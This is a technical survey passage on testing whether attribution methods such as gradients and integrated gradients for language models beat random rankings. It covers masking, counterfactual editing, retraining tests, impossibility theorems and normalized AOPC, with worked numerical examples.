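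Redundancy is one plausible reason a score can be good at choosing which tokens to keep but poor at choosing which to remove. A few adjectives can preserve the answer "Positive", but removing them leaves others that support it. Another reason may be that the model redistributes its attention over the remaining tokens when some are removed, which is hard to predict from a gradient measured on the intact prompt. Huang and Chan ran a version of the test in which the model reuses its attention weights from the original prompt. For the two smaller models, the gradient-based scores then beat random on comprehensiveness in 24 of 30 combinations, compared with 17 of 30 in the ordinary version, though a few of those leads are as small as 0.001.

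The least encouraging finding is that the methods mostly beat random rankings only when $\pi$ is above 0.5, meaning that more than half of the prompt counts as important. Huang and Chan leave open whether the model needs that much context or whether the scores put the top tokens in the wrong order. This advantage is of little use to someone who reads only the five most strongly highlighted words in a prompt.

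### Letting another model rewrite the words

Zeros are as strange to a text generator as mask tokens are. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, avoid both by having a second language model fill the gaps. They train this editor on texts with 5% to 50% of the tokens hidden, together with each text's label, until it can restore the original. The test then goes as follows:

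1. The model under test, Gemma-2b, classifies a text, and an attribution ranks the tokens.
2. The editor receives the text without its top 10% of tokens, along with the *second* most likely label, and fills the gaps to suit that label.
3. If Gemma's prediction doesn't flip, the editor gets 20% of the tokens, then 30%, up to 50%.

A good ranking flips more predictions with fewer changes. The test includes a random ranking. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tried one copy of Gemma that they had fine-tuned for each task and one general instruction-following copy, with 200 texts per dataset and three different editors. All the scores are contrastive. These are the shares of flipped predictions, in per cent, averaged over the editors:

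| Gemma-2b | Dataset | Random | Gradient ($L_2$ norm) | Input times gradient | IG | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | SST-2 | 21.5 | 66.2 | 32.0 | 19.8 | 53.5 |
| Fine-tuned | IMDB | 35.7 | 74.5 | 51.3 | 35.3 | 58.7 |
| Fine-tuned | AG News | 17.5 | 19.5 | 21.8 | 17.3 | 23.8 |
| Instruction-following | SST-2 | 20.8 | 33.0 | 26.7 | 23.7 | 29.5 |
| Instruction-following | IMDB | 38.7 | 38.5 | 45.7 | 45.3 | 34.0 |
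| Instruction-following | AG News | 18.8 | 13.5 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 18.2 |

On the fine-tuned model and film reviews, the gradient score flips two to three times as many predictions as a random ranking, while integrated gradients is no better than random. On the instruction-following model, the differences are much smaller, and no score beats random on news articles. With 200 texts, a flip rate near 20% has a standard error of almost 3 points, so many of the gaps in the lower half of the table could be chance. On IMDB with the instruction-following model, the gradient score and the random ranking flip equally many predictions, but the gradient score changes slightly fewer tokens (42.8% against 45.8%, counting a failure as 50%).

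The test's design partly explains the gradient score's large lead. The editor can write whatever helps the new label, so it can turn "a film" into "a disaster" even if Gemma's original prediction didn't depend on "film". The test therefore rewards finding places where a change *could* sway the model, which is close to what a gradient measures. IG instead measures how much the existing word contributes compared with no word, which is arguably closer to what people mean by reliance.

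Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also measured how unusual the altered texts were. They called a text out-of-distribution if Gemma gave it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. When they replaced IG's top tokens in SST-2 sentences with mask tokens, 97.8% of the results were out-of-distribution for the instruction-following model, compared with between 0.7% and 8.7% of the editors' versions. The rate also depends on which method picks the tokens, even when the number of tokens is the same. Deleting tokens chosen by the gradient score made 21.9% of texts out-of-distribution, while deleting those chosen by IG made 77.4% out-of-distribution.

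For the fine-tuned model, the rate was close to zero in every condition, which the researchers interpret as resilience to damaged input. A better explanation may be that the detector had stopped working. It flagged at most 0.5% of texts with mask tokens, although it was calibrated to flag 1% of ordinary sentences. The researchers also note that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect odd text.

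### Comparisons without a random ranking

In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, absence means that the token at a position could have been anything. The score of a prompt token $p_\mu$ is

$$A_\mu=\log\frac{P(\mathbf{r}\mid\mathbf{p})}{P(\mathbf{r}\mid\mathbf{p}\text{ without }p_\mu)}$$

A decoder-only model doesn't output the denominator directly, but one can calculate it by trying every vocabulary entry at that position and averaging the answer's probability, weighted by how well each entry fits the rest of the prompt. Suppose only the original token and one alternative fit, both equally well, and the answer has a probability of 0.6 with the original and 0.1 with the alternative. The denominator is then 0.35, and the score is $\ln(0.6/0.35)=0.54$.

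This is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the answer, given the rest of the prompt. Unlike word-label mutual information, it depends on the model. A negative score means that other tokens would have made the answer more likely. In one example, Llama-3.2-1B gave a garbled answer to a question that began with "Passage", which its tokenizer splits into "Pass" and "age". The token "age" had a negative score, and the model ranked "entence" higher in its place. Replacing "Passage" with "Sentence" made the answer coherent, and so did replacing it with the nonsense word "Passentence".

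The paper compares this score with input times gradient and four other methods on six small models and seven prompts. It reports, from charts, that the new score was usually better or close behind on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and two related measures. The comparison does not include integrated gradients. It also has no random ranking, so it can indicate which method did better on these seven prompts, but not whether any method, including input times gradient, did better than chance.

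Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used attributions to study why models make mistakes on common benchmarks. They compared the gradient with two forms of relevance propagation, which pass shares of the output back through the layers to the input tokens. In practice, this works like input times gradient with modified slopes. For 60 mistakes, they counted how many top-ranked tokens they had to mask before the model no longer preferred the wrong token. With the two forms of relevance propagation, they had to mask 1.7 and 2.0 tokens on average, and masking always succeeded. With the gradient, they had to mask 3.7 on average, and masking succeeded in 96.7% of cases.

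Relevance propagation clearly did better than the gradient. Without a random ranking, we can't judge whether the gradient's 3.7 is a good result, because that depends on how easily masking corrects the mistakes. If masking any one of $k$ tokens corrects the mistake in a prompt of 54 tokens, the average length for one of the benchmarks, a random ranking reaches the first of them after $55/(k+1)$ tokens on average. If $k$ is 3, that is about 14 tokens, and the gradient looks good. If $k$ is 15, it is 3.4, and the gradient is no better than chance. On the agentic benchmark, where prompts average over 12,000 tokens, a random ranking would probably do very badly, but Tan and colleagues don't report the results by benchmark. A random ranking would have taken less compute than any method they compared.

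In one case, the model had to write a travel plan without commas but used one anyway. Relevance propagation highlighted "not allowed" and "commas", while the gradient highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean". This makes the relevance propagation explanation more plausible, but plausibility alone isn't evidence of faithfulness.

### Steps and normalization in integrated gradients

IG's poor results on Gemma may reflect the settings more than the method. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five points on the path, and Huang and Chan used 16, while Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300. We can roughly gauge the error from using too few points with the saturating function from the start, $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$. Its output rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1, and IG's attribution should equal that rise.

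| Points on the path | 5 | 16 | 50 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG score | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

An error this large doesn't affect a ranking if it shrinks every token's score equally, but tokens whose effect saturates early will lose more than others. The error also depends on where the points are placed. With five points in the middle of their intervals instead of at the ends, the score is 0.95. Neither paper reports whether its IG scores add up to the change in output, which would have shown how large the error was. Using more than a hundred points seems to improve little, as Bastings and colleagues found on BERT. Even 16 points take a long time with a large model. On IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, Huang and Chan needed 6.45 seconds per text for IG and 0.63 for the gradient score.

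Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's contrastive version of IG also scales the scores for the chosen label and the foil to the same overall length before subtracting one from the other, which can change how tokens rank. Suppose two tokens score 10 and 2 for the chosen label, and 8 and 1 for the foil. The first token adds 2 to the difference between the labels and the second adds 1. After scaling, the scores are 0.981 and 0.196 for the label and 0.992 and 0.124 for the foil, so the differences are −0.01 and 0.07, and the order reverses. Plain subtraction would have kept the order and preserved completeness. The only other method they scaled this way, a version of SHAP, also did no better than random on the fine-tuned model. That could be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to attribute the poor result to IG yet.

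### Reference inputs and word-by-word paths

The choice of reference input greatly affected IG's precision on BERT, but none of the studies of decoder-only models repeated that comparison. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used zeros as the reference throughout, and Huang and Chan didn't vary theirs either.

The usual references may all work poorly on these models. Padding tokens only fill up short texts in a batch, and a decoder-only model normally ignores them in training, so their embeddings may be meaningless. A mask token has the same problem unless the model was trained with it. Zeros pose a different problem because Llama, Mistral and Gemma divide each token's vector by its own size before the first attention layer. A vector at 20% of its length therefore enters that layer nearly the same as at full length, differing only because of a small constant that prevents division by zero. The shortened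 vector also bypasses the layer, so the model's output can still change somewhat along the path. But much of the change may happen very close to zero, where a path with five points has none.

The path is also a choice. Ordinary IG fades in all the words together, so every point before the last is a blend of partly present words. Enguehard's sequential integrated gradients (2023), which Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite but don't test, fades in one word at a time and leaves the others intact. For "not bad" and the function $f(n,b)=n+b-2nb$, ordinary IG gave both words a score of zero. In the sequential version, "bad" stays fixed at $b=1$ while "not" fades in, so the slope for "not" is $1-2b=-1$ all along the path and "not" scores −1. By symmetry, "bad" also scores −1. These scores correctly reflect that deleting either word flips the prediction, but they violate completeness because they add up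 to −2 while the output is the same for the reference and the sentence.

Something else follows from moving only one word. By the same chain-rule argument that gives completeness, the word's total score is

$$f(\mathbf{x})-f(\mathbf{x}\text{ with token }t\text{ at its reference})$$

and this is just leave-one-out. With enough points, the word-by-word path uses dozens of gradients to approximate a difference that takes one extra run of the model.

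The Gemma experiment therefore tests the path indirectly, since its leave-one-out scores also set the token's embedding to zero. With the fine-tuned model on SST-2, leave-one-out flipped 53.5% of predictions and ordinary IG flipped 19.8%. With the instruction-following model on IMDB, leave-one-out flipped 34.0% and ordinary IG 45.3%. The word-by-word path seems to help a great deal on the fine-tuned model but not reliably on the instruction-following one. Part of the difference isn't due to the path, however, because the five points and the scaling affect only the IG scores.

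### A model that never learned what absence means

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from August 2026, treats these difficulties as a single problem. Measuring how much a token matters requires comparing the prompt with a version without that token. An autoregressive model learns to predict each token from a complete sequence of earlier ones, so it never learns a representation of "no information at this position". The model treats any replacement for the missing token as ordinary input, and the result depends on how the model extrapolates. The paper concludes that left-to-right prediction causes the problem, and recommends models that learn by filling in masked text instead.

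The diagnosis fits the evidence well. Nearly every masked sentence was out-of-distribution for the instruction-following Gemma, and zeroing a token's embedding doesn't remove the token. In the first attention layer of a Llama model, a zeroed token gets an attention logit of 0, an ordinary value, so it still draws attention away from real words while contributing nothing.

The diagnosis does not fully support the conclusion. A generator might learn a mask token through masked fine-tuning, although nobody has shown that this works as well as it does for classifiers. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* defines absence for an ordinary autoregressive model without a special token, by averaging over every possible replacement for the missing text. Every prompt in that average consists of real tokens, and replacements that fit the context badly get little weight.

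The obstacle there is the amount of computation. With a prompt of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, scoring a single answer requires 6.4 million runs of the model. The paper proposes trying only the most probable replacements. Trying 20 per position would take 1,000 runs, still about 60 times the number of gradients Huang and Chan's IG needed, though each run takes less computation than a gradient.

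## What beating a random ranking does and does not prove

A table of word-label mutual information can beat random rankings without using the model. In the 2026 version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo prove that losing all information about the model can even improve an attribution's score in retraining tests.

### Processing cannot add information

Their argument starts from the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. If $A$ depends on $Z$, and someone calculates $\tilde A$ from $A$ alone, perhaps adding some random noise, then

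$$I(Z;\tilde A)\le I(Z;A)$$

A witness who reports a coin toss correctly 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits of information about it. If a clerk mishears the report 10% of the time, the clerk's notes match the toss 82% of the time and provide only 0.32 bits. Even a clerk who never misheard couldn't get more than 0.53 bits from the report.

Here $Z$ is the model together with the attribution method, $A$ is the list of scores, and $\tilde A$ is the list after some processing, such as smoothing. The processing may use the scores but not the input, the label or the model. The scores depend on the input as well as on the model, so Song and colleagues hold the input $X$ fixed and ask how much the scores still vary with the model:

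$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

For a fixed input, $\tilde A$ depends on $Z$ only through $A$, so the inequality applies. Averaging over inputs then proves the theorem.

The accuracy of a retrained classifier, however, depends on how much information the masked input $X'$ still contains about the label, $I(X';Y)$, which the theorem does not limit. Processing may therefore destroy information about the model and still improve the ROAR score by lowering $I(X';Y)$.

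### A counterexample with two features

In their counterexample, each input has two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Both are fair coin tosses with the values 0 and 1, and the label is $X_1$. A third fair toss sets $Z$ to 1 or 2, which indicates the feature that the model relies on. The scores are $(2,1)$ if $Z=1$ and $(1,2)$ if $Z=2$, so they reveal $Z$ completely. Now replace them with

$$(A_1+A_2,\;A_1+A_2-\varepsilon),\qquad 0<\varepsilon<1$$

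The sum is 3 in both cases, so the new scores are always $(3,3-\varepsilon)$ and reveal nothing about $Z$.

Next, set the higher-scored feature to 0 and retrain. The processed scores always remove $X_1$, and the new classifier can only guess. The original scores remove $X_1$ half the time and $X_2$ half the time, exactly as a random ranking would. Counting the cases gives these values:

| Scores | Bits about the model | Bits about the label left in the input | Best retrained accuracy |
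|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.34 | 75% |
| Random | 0 | 0.34 | 75% |
| Processed | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The fully informative attribution ties with the random ranking, and the uninformative one beats it.

The example is a slightly unfair test of attributions, because a model that relies on $X_2$ does no better than guessing. A model that had learned the task would rely on $X_1$, and its scores would do as well as the processed ones. The processed scores, like a table of word counts, succeed because they encode a fact about the dataset, that $X_1$ determines the label.

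The result reverses without retraining. Suppose the model relies on one of two features and outputs its value. Setting that feature to 0 changes the output half the time, and setting the other to 0 never does. Setting the top-ranked feature to 0 therefore changes the output in 50% of cases under the original scores, but in only 25% under the processed scores or the random ranking. The counterexample is thus an objection only to masking tests that use retraining.

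### Blurred scores and random blocks

Song and colleagues then processed image scores in two ways. A Gaussian filter replaces each pixel's score with a weighted average of the scores around it, and max-pooling replaces it with the highest score in a small square. They tested both on nine sets of scores for each of three datasets, removing 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, which gave 81 comparisons for each method. The Gaussian filter lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of them, and max-pooling did so in 74. On ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to reduce leakage through the shape of the mask, the counts were 78 and 76.

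These counts show only the direction of the change, and some of the differences are small. More fundamentally, the theorem rules out only a gain in information, and a ranking can improve without one. Reversing a good ranking, for example, makes it bad but preserves all its information about the model. Similarly, averaging neighbouring scores may remove noise and make the ranking more faithful, in which case the better ROAR score reflects a real improvement.

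The objection doesn't work for a second experiment, which involves no attribution at all. On CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, Song and colleagues removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area. These are the retrained accuracies:

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
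| Random block | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Neither random pixels nor random blocks contain any information about the model, yet at 50% removal their accuracies differ by 43 points. Each missing pixel has neighbours that look much the same, while a large block can hide the whole bird. An attribution that left an accuracy of 0.50 would beat random pixels by 21 points and lose to random blocks by 22.

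The same effect probably influences comparisons between attribution methods. For unprocessed masks, smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy across methods. Part of this may be legitimate, because a method that finds the bird will produce a smooth mask. But a reader who sees only the accuracies can't separate the two explanations.

### Random tokens, words and spans

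"Random" can refer to many controls, and beating one doesn't imply beating the others. Song and colleagues did not test text and warn that the bias may take a different form there. Text has at least three corresponding controls.

The usual control ranks single tokens at random, which often leaves words half visible. When it masks 20% of the tokens, it hides both halves of a two-token word only about 4% of the time, and the model may guess a half-hidden word from the remaining half.

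Masking a random 20% of words hides any given word completely 20% of the time, whereas masking random tokens often hides only part of a word. An attribution that gives similar scores to both halves of a word also tends to hide whole words, so it could beat a random token ranking even if it chose the words by chance. This problem should be worst in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into many tokens. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports an 8.1-fold expansion into tokens for Hindi with GPT-2, compared with 1.8-fold for French.

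Masking ten consecutive words can remove an entire clause, including its negation, while masking ten scattered words damages more sentences but leaves more of each intact. Neighbouring words are much less alike than neighbouring pixels, so it is hard to predict whether a contiguous or a scattered random control does more harm.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of random control matters for text too. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans, each with a random control of the same type. One of their measures is an explanation's average precision in finding the words that people marked as important. On FEVER with a BART classifier, random span pairs reached 69.5% and random single tokens 60.9%. This measures plausibility,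 not faithfulness, but neither control used the model.

A random ranking can also be too hard to beat. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes a biomedical abstract in which the top-ranked fifth of the tokens repeated "aliskiren", "from" and "in". Random tokens had fewer repeats, so they covered more of the text's content and could preserve the prediction better. An attribution may therefore score worse than random tokens on sufficiency simply because it gave every copy of an important word a high score.

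One way to deal with these differences is to copy the shape of the attribution's mask. Sliding the mask to a random position in the text keeps the number of masked tokens and the lengths of the runs, but breaks the connection with particular words. Using the mask from another text of the same length would also keep any preference for certain positions, such as the first-token preference that Kamp and colleagues found.

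### When integrated gradients can do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for certain questions about a model, integrated gradients (IG) can do no better than guessing. This seems to conflict with the many experiments in which IG beat random rankings.

The questions concern small changes. Take a model that decides on loans and an applicant with a certain income. If the income went up slightly, would the model's output rise, fall or stay the same? A user who sees only the attribution has to choose between two candidate answers. Specificity is the probability of choosing the first answer when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of choosing the second when *it* is true. Both refer to the model on which the user does worst. A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 50% on both.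 One who always gives the first answer gets 100% and 0%. The theorem is that no user can do better than this:

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

It holds under three assumptions:

1. The attribution is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function. IG and SHAP satisfy both conditions.
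2. The reference input lies outside the range of small changes in question. (If the reference is a distribution, some of it has to lie outside.)
3. The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually qualify.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but get the same score. A version with one feature, the input at $x=1$ and the reference at 0 is enough to show how. Draw straight lines between these points:

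| Behaviour near $x=1$ | $f(0)$ | $f(0.9)$ | $f(1)$ | $f(1.1)$ | Gradient | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falls | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 1 |
| Stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Completeness requires the IG score to equal $f(1)-f(0)$, which is 1 in every row, regardless of how the model behaves near the input. The gradient differs across all three rows. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for sufficiently small changes, the gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature.

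Trained networks may be very different from the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables, three of images and none of text. They used attribution scores to predict, for changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, whether raising the feature increases the output and whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all. IG and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient sometimes did much better on tables but not on images.

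*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives another impossibility result, for linear feature attribution, that applies even to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, so considering only simple models does not help.

### Why IG can still beat random under masking

A masking test compares the input with a point far from it. In the table above, setting the feature to 0 lowers the output by 1 in every row, which is exactly the IG score. IG therefore correctly predicts the effect of masking in these three models, even though it can't distinguish between them.

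With several features, the match is no longer exact, as the "not bad" example showed. So theory doesn't guarantee that IG will beat random rankings under masking, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. Experiments can test whether it does, but their results describe averages over a few trained classifiers, not the worst possible one.

It is safer to use the same "empty" input for IG and the masking test. If IG starts from zeros but the test uses mask tokens, the mask may be close enough to the word to fall within the range in question while zero is still outside it. The theorem can then apply to the masking test itself.

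A good masking result still doesn't justify treating an IG score as a measure of sensitivity. A high score for "good" is no evidence that changing it to "very good" would raise the output further, and a score near zero doesn't mean that changing the word would leave the output the same.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend putting the question to the model directly, by running it on many altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the feature, and the aim is to detect whether any change up to $\delta$ moves the output by at least $\varepsilon$. With $n$ random trials, specificity is 1 and

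$$\text{sensitivity}=1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five trials give a sensitivity of 92%. For ten features that change together, a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials. The same advice for masking applies to leave-one-out.

### Matching the budget

A fair control must first use the same number of tokens as the method being tested. Matching the number is harder when explanations come in different units, since one pair of spans may cover a dozen tokens. Sun and colleagues count the distinct tokens in the top three span pairs of each text and have every other method mask that many tokens in the same text.

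The random control matches only the average masking budget over the dataset, which can bias the comparison. Suppose masking $m$ tokens flips the prediction with probability $1-0.8^m$, whichever tokens they are. If one text has a budget of 2 tokens and another has a budget of 10, masking by attribution score flips their predictions with probability 36% and 89%, or 63% on average. A random control that masks 6 tokens in each text flips them with probability 74%. The control looks better only because it spreads its masks evenly. Matching the budget for each text avoids this bias.

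Single-token explanations, including IG, still beat the random control on comprehensiveness for both classifiers (BERT and BART) and both datasets (SNLI and FEVER). If the bias worked as in the example, it put them at a disadvantage, which makes the result more convincing. However, the IG-based version for pairs of tokens mostly did worse than random. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the 2026 thesis that includes this study, acknowledges that the framework accounts only for differences in token counts, not for word fragments or repetitions.

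Both rankings must also draw from the same pool of tokens. BERT adds a marker at the start and end of every text. If a random ranking masks two tokens out of eight word tokens and two markers, it hides only 1.6 word tokens on average, while an attribution restricted to the words hides two. This difference favors the attribution, but including the markers can also favor the random ranking, because a classifier may compute its prediction from the start marker, and masking that could do far more damage than masking any word. The same issue arises with the instruction given to an instruction-following model, since masking "classify the sentiment" removes the task but leaves the evidence in place.

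### How many random draws

To guard against lucky draws, Basu and Chakraborty draw 50 random sets of tokens for every text, each as large as the attribution's top 20%. They keep only the chosen tokens, measure how much of the prediction survives, and report the win rate, which is the share of random sets that the attribution beats. For each text there is also a p-value,

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random sets that do at least as well}}{\text{number of draws}+1}$$

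With 50 random draws, the p-value can't be lower than $1/51$, or about 0.02. In an example from Basu and Chakraborty, an attribution beats 46 of 50 random sets, which gives a p-value of $5/51$, or 0.098. They take the 92% win rate as strong evidence of faithfulness, but on a single text it is fairly weak evidence, and it becomes strong only if the pattern recurs over many texts.

The tests covered seven language models, from GPT-2 to models with 8 billion parameters, on four English datasets with 500 texts each. With the remaining tokens deleted, 18 of 56 win rates were below 50%. These were 14 of the 28 win rates for the gradient and four of the 28 for attention. In the failures, the gradient often gave its highest scores to function words at the start of the sentence.

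Not all 18 are real failures. If a ranking is no better than chance, its win rate on one text is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, and its average over 500 texts will usually be within 2.6 points of 50%. Six of the 18 lie between 47.4% and 49.6%, which is about what chance could produce. Others are clearly too low to be chance, such as the gradient's 29.5% win rate for GPT-2 on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations. On the same dataset, the gradient's win rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 97.2%.

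Even a clear win over a random ranking can depend on how the test removes tokens, so a claim that a score beats random is incomplete without the removal method. Basu and Chakraborty repeated the experiment, replacing words with ones from other texts instead of deleting them. On e-SNLI with Llama-3.2, attention's win rate fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, while the gradient's hardly changed (83.7% and 83.4%). Five of the 28 combinations for attention crossed the 55% line that they treat as the minimum for positive evidence.

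### Comparing margins across models

If IG beats random rankings by 0.1 on one classifier and by 0.3 on another, it is not necessarily more faithful on the second. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) remove the tokens one by one until none are left and average the drop in output over all the steps. They show that the best and worst possible values of this average differ between models. On short Yelp reviews, the best possible value was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier, so a value of 0.25 is close to the maximum for the first and far below it for the second.

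They explain this with four small models, each with four features that are all 1. Two are weighted sums, with the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2. The other two are

$$0.7\,(x_1\text{ or }x_2)+0.3\,(x_3\text{ or }x_4)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.7\,(x_1\text{ and }x_2)+0.3\,(x_3\text{ and }x_4)$$

Their remedy is to find the lower and upper limits for each model and input, and to rescale:

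$$\text{normalized value}=\frac{\text{value}-\text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit}-\text{lower limit}}$$

The limits below are from Edin and colleagues, and averaging over all possible orders gives the values for random rankings:

| Model | Lower limit | Random | Upper limit | Random, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even weights | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Uneven weights | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
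| "Or" | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| "And" | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 | 0.67 |

For the weighted sums, a perfect ranking beats random by 0.125 on the first model and 0.275 on the second, so subtracting the random value is not enough to make scores comparable across models. Normalization gives a perfect ranking a value of 1 on both.

Normalization doesn't replace the random control. A normalized value of 0.5 is better than chance for the "or" model, whose features are redundant, and worse than chance for the "and" model. Normalizing with the random value instead of the lower limit would solve this, because chance would then be 0 and a perfect ranking 1 on every model.

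Finding the limits takes a beam search like Zhou and Shah's, run once for each limit. Keeping the five best orders was enough on four of five datasets, but AG News required 1,000. With five orders, the search took about a minute on BERT for a text of 100 tokens and ten minutes for one of 512. As with RACU, an absolute ranking may not be able to go as high as a signed one.

Normalization is usually unnecessary for checking whether an attribution beats random on a single model. Edin and colleagues compared rankings before and after normalization, using a correlation that is 1 when two orders agree completely. The correlation was between 0.81 and 0.99 across the five datasets when they ranked attribution methods on the same model, but fell as low as 0.25 when they ranked models against one another.
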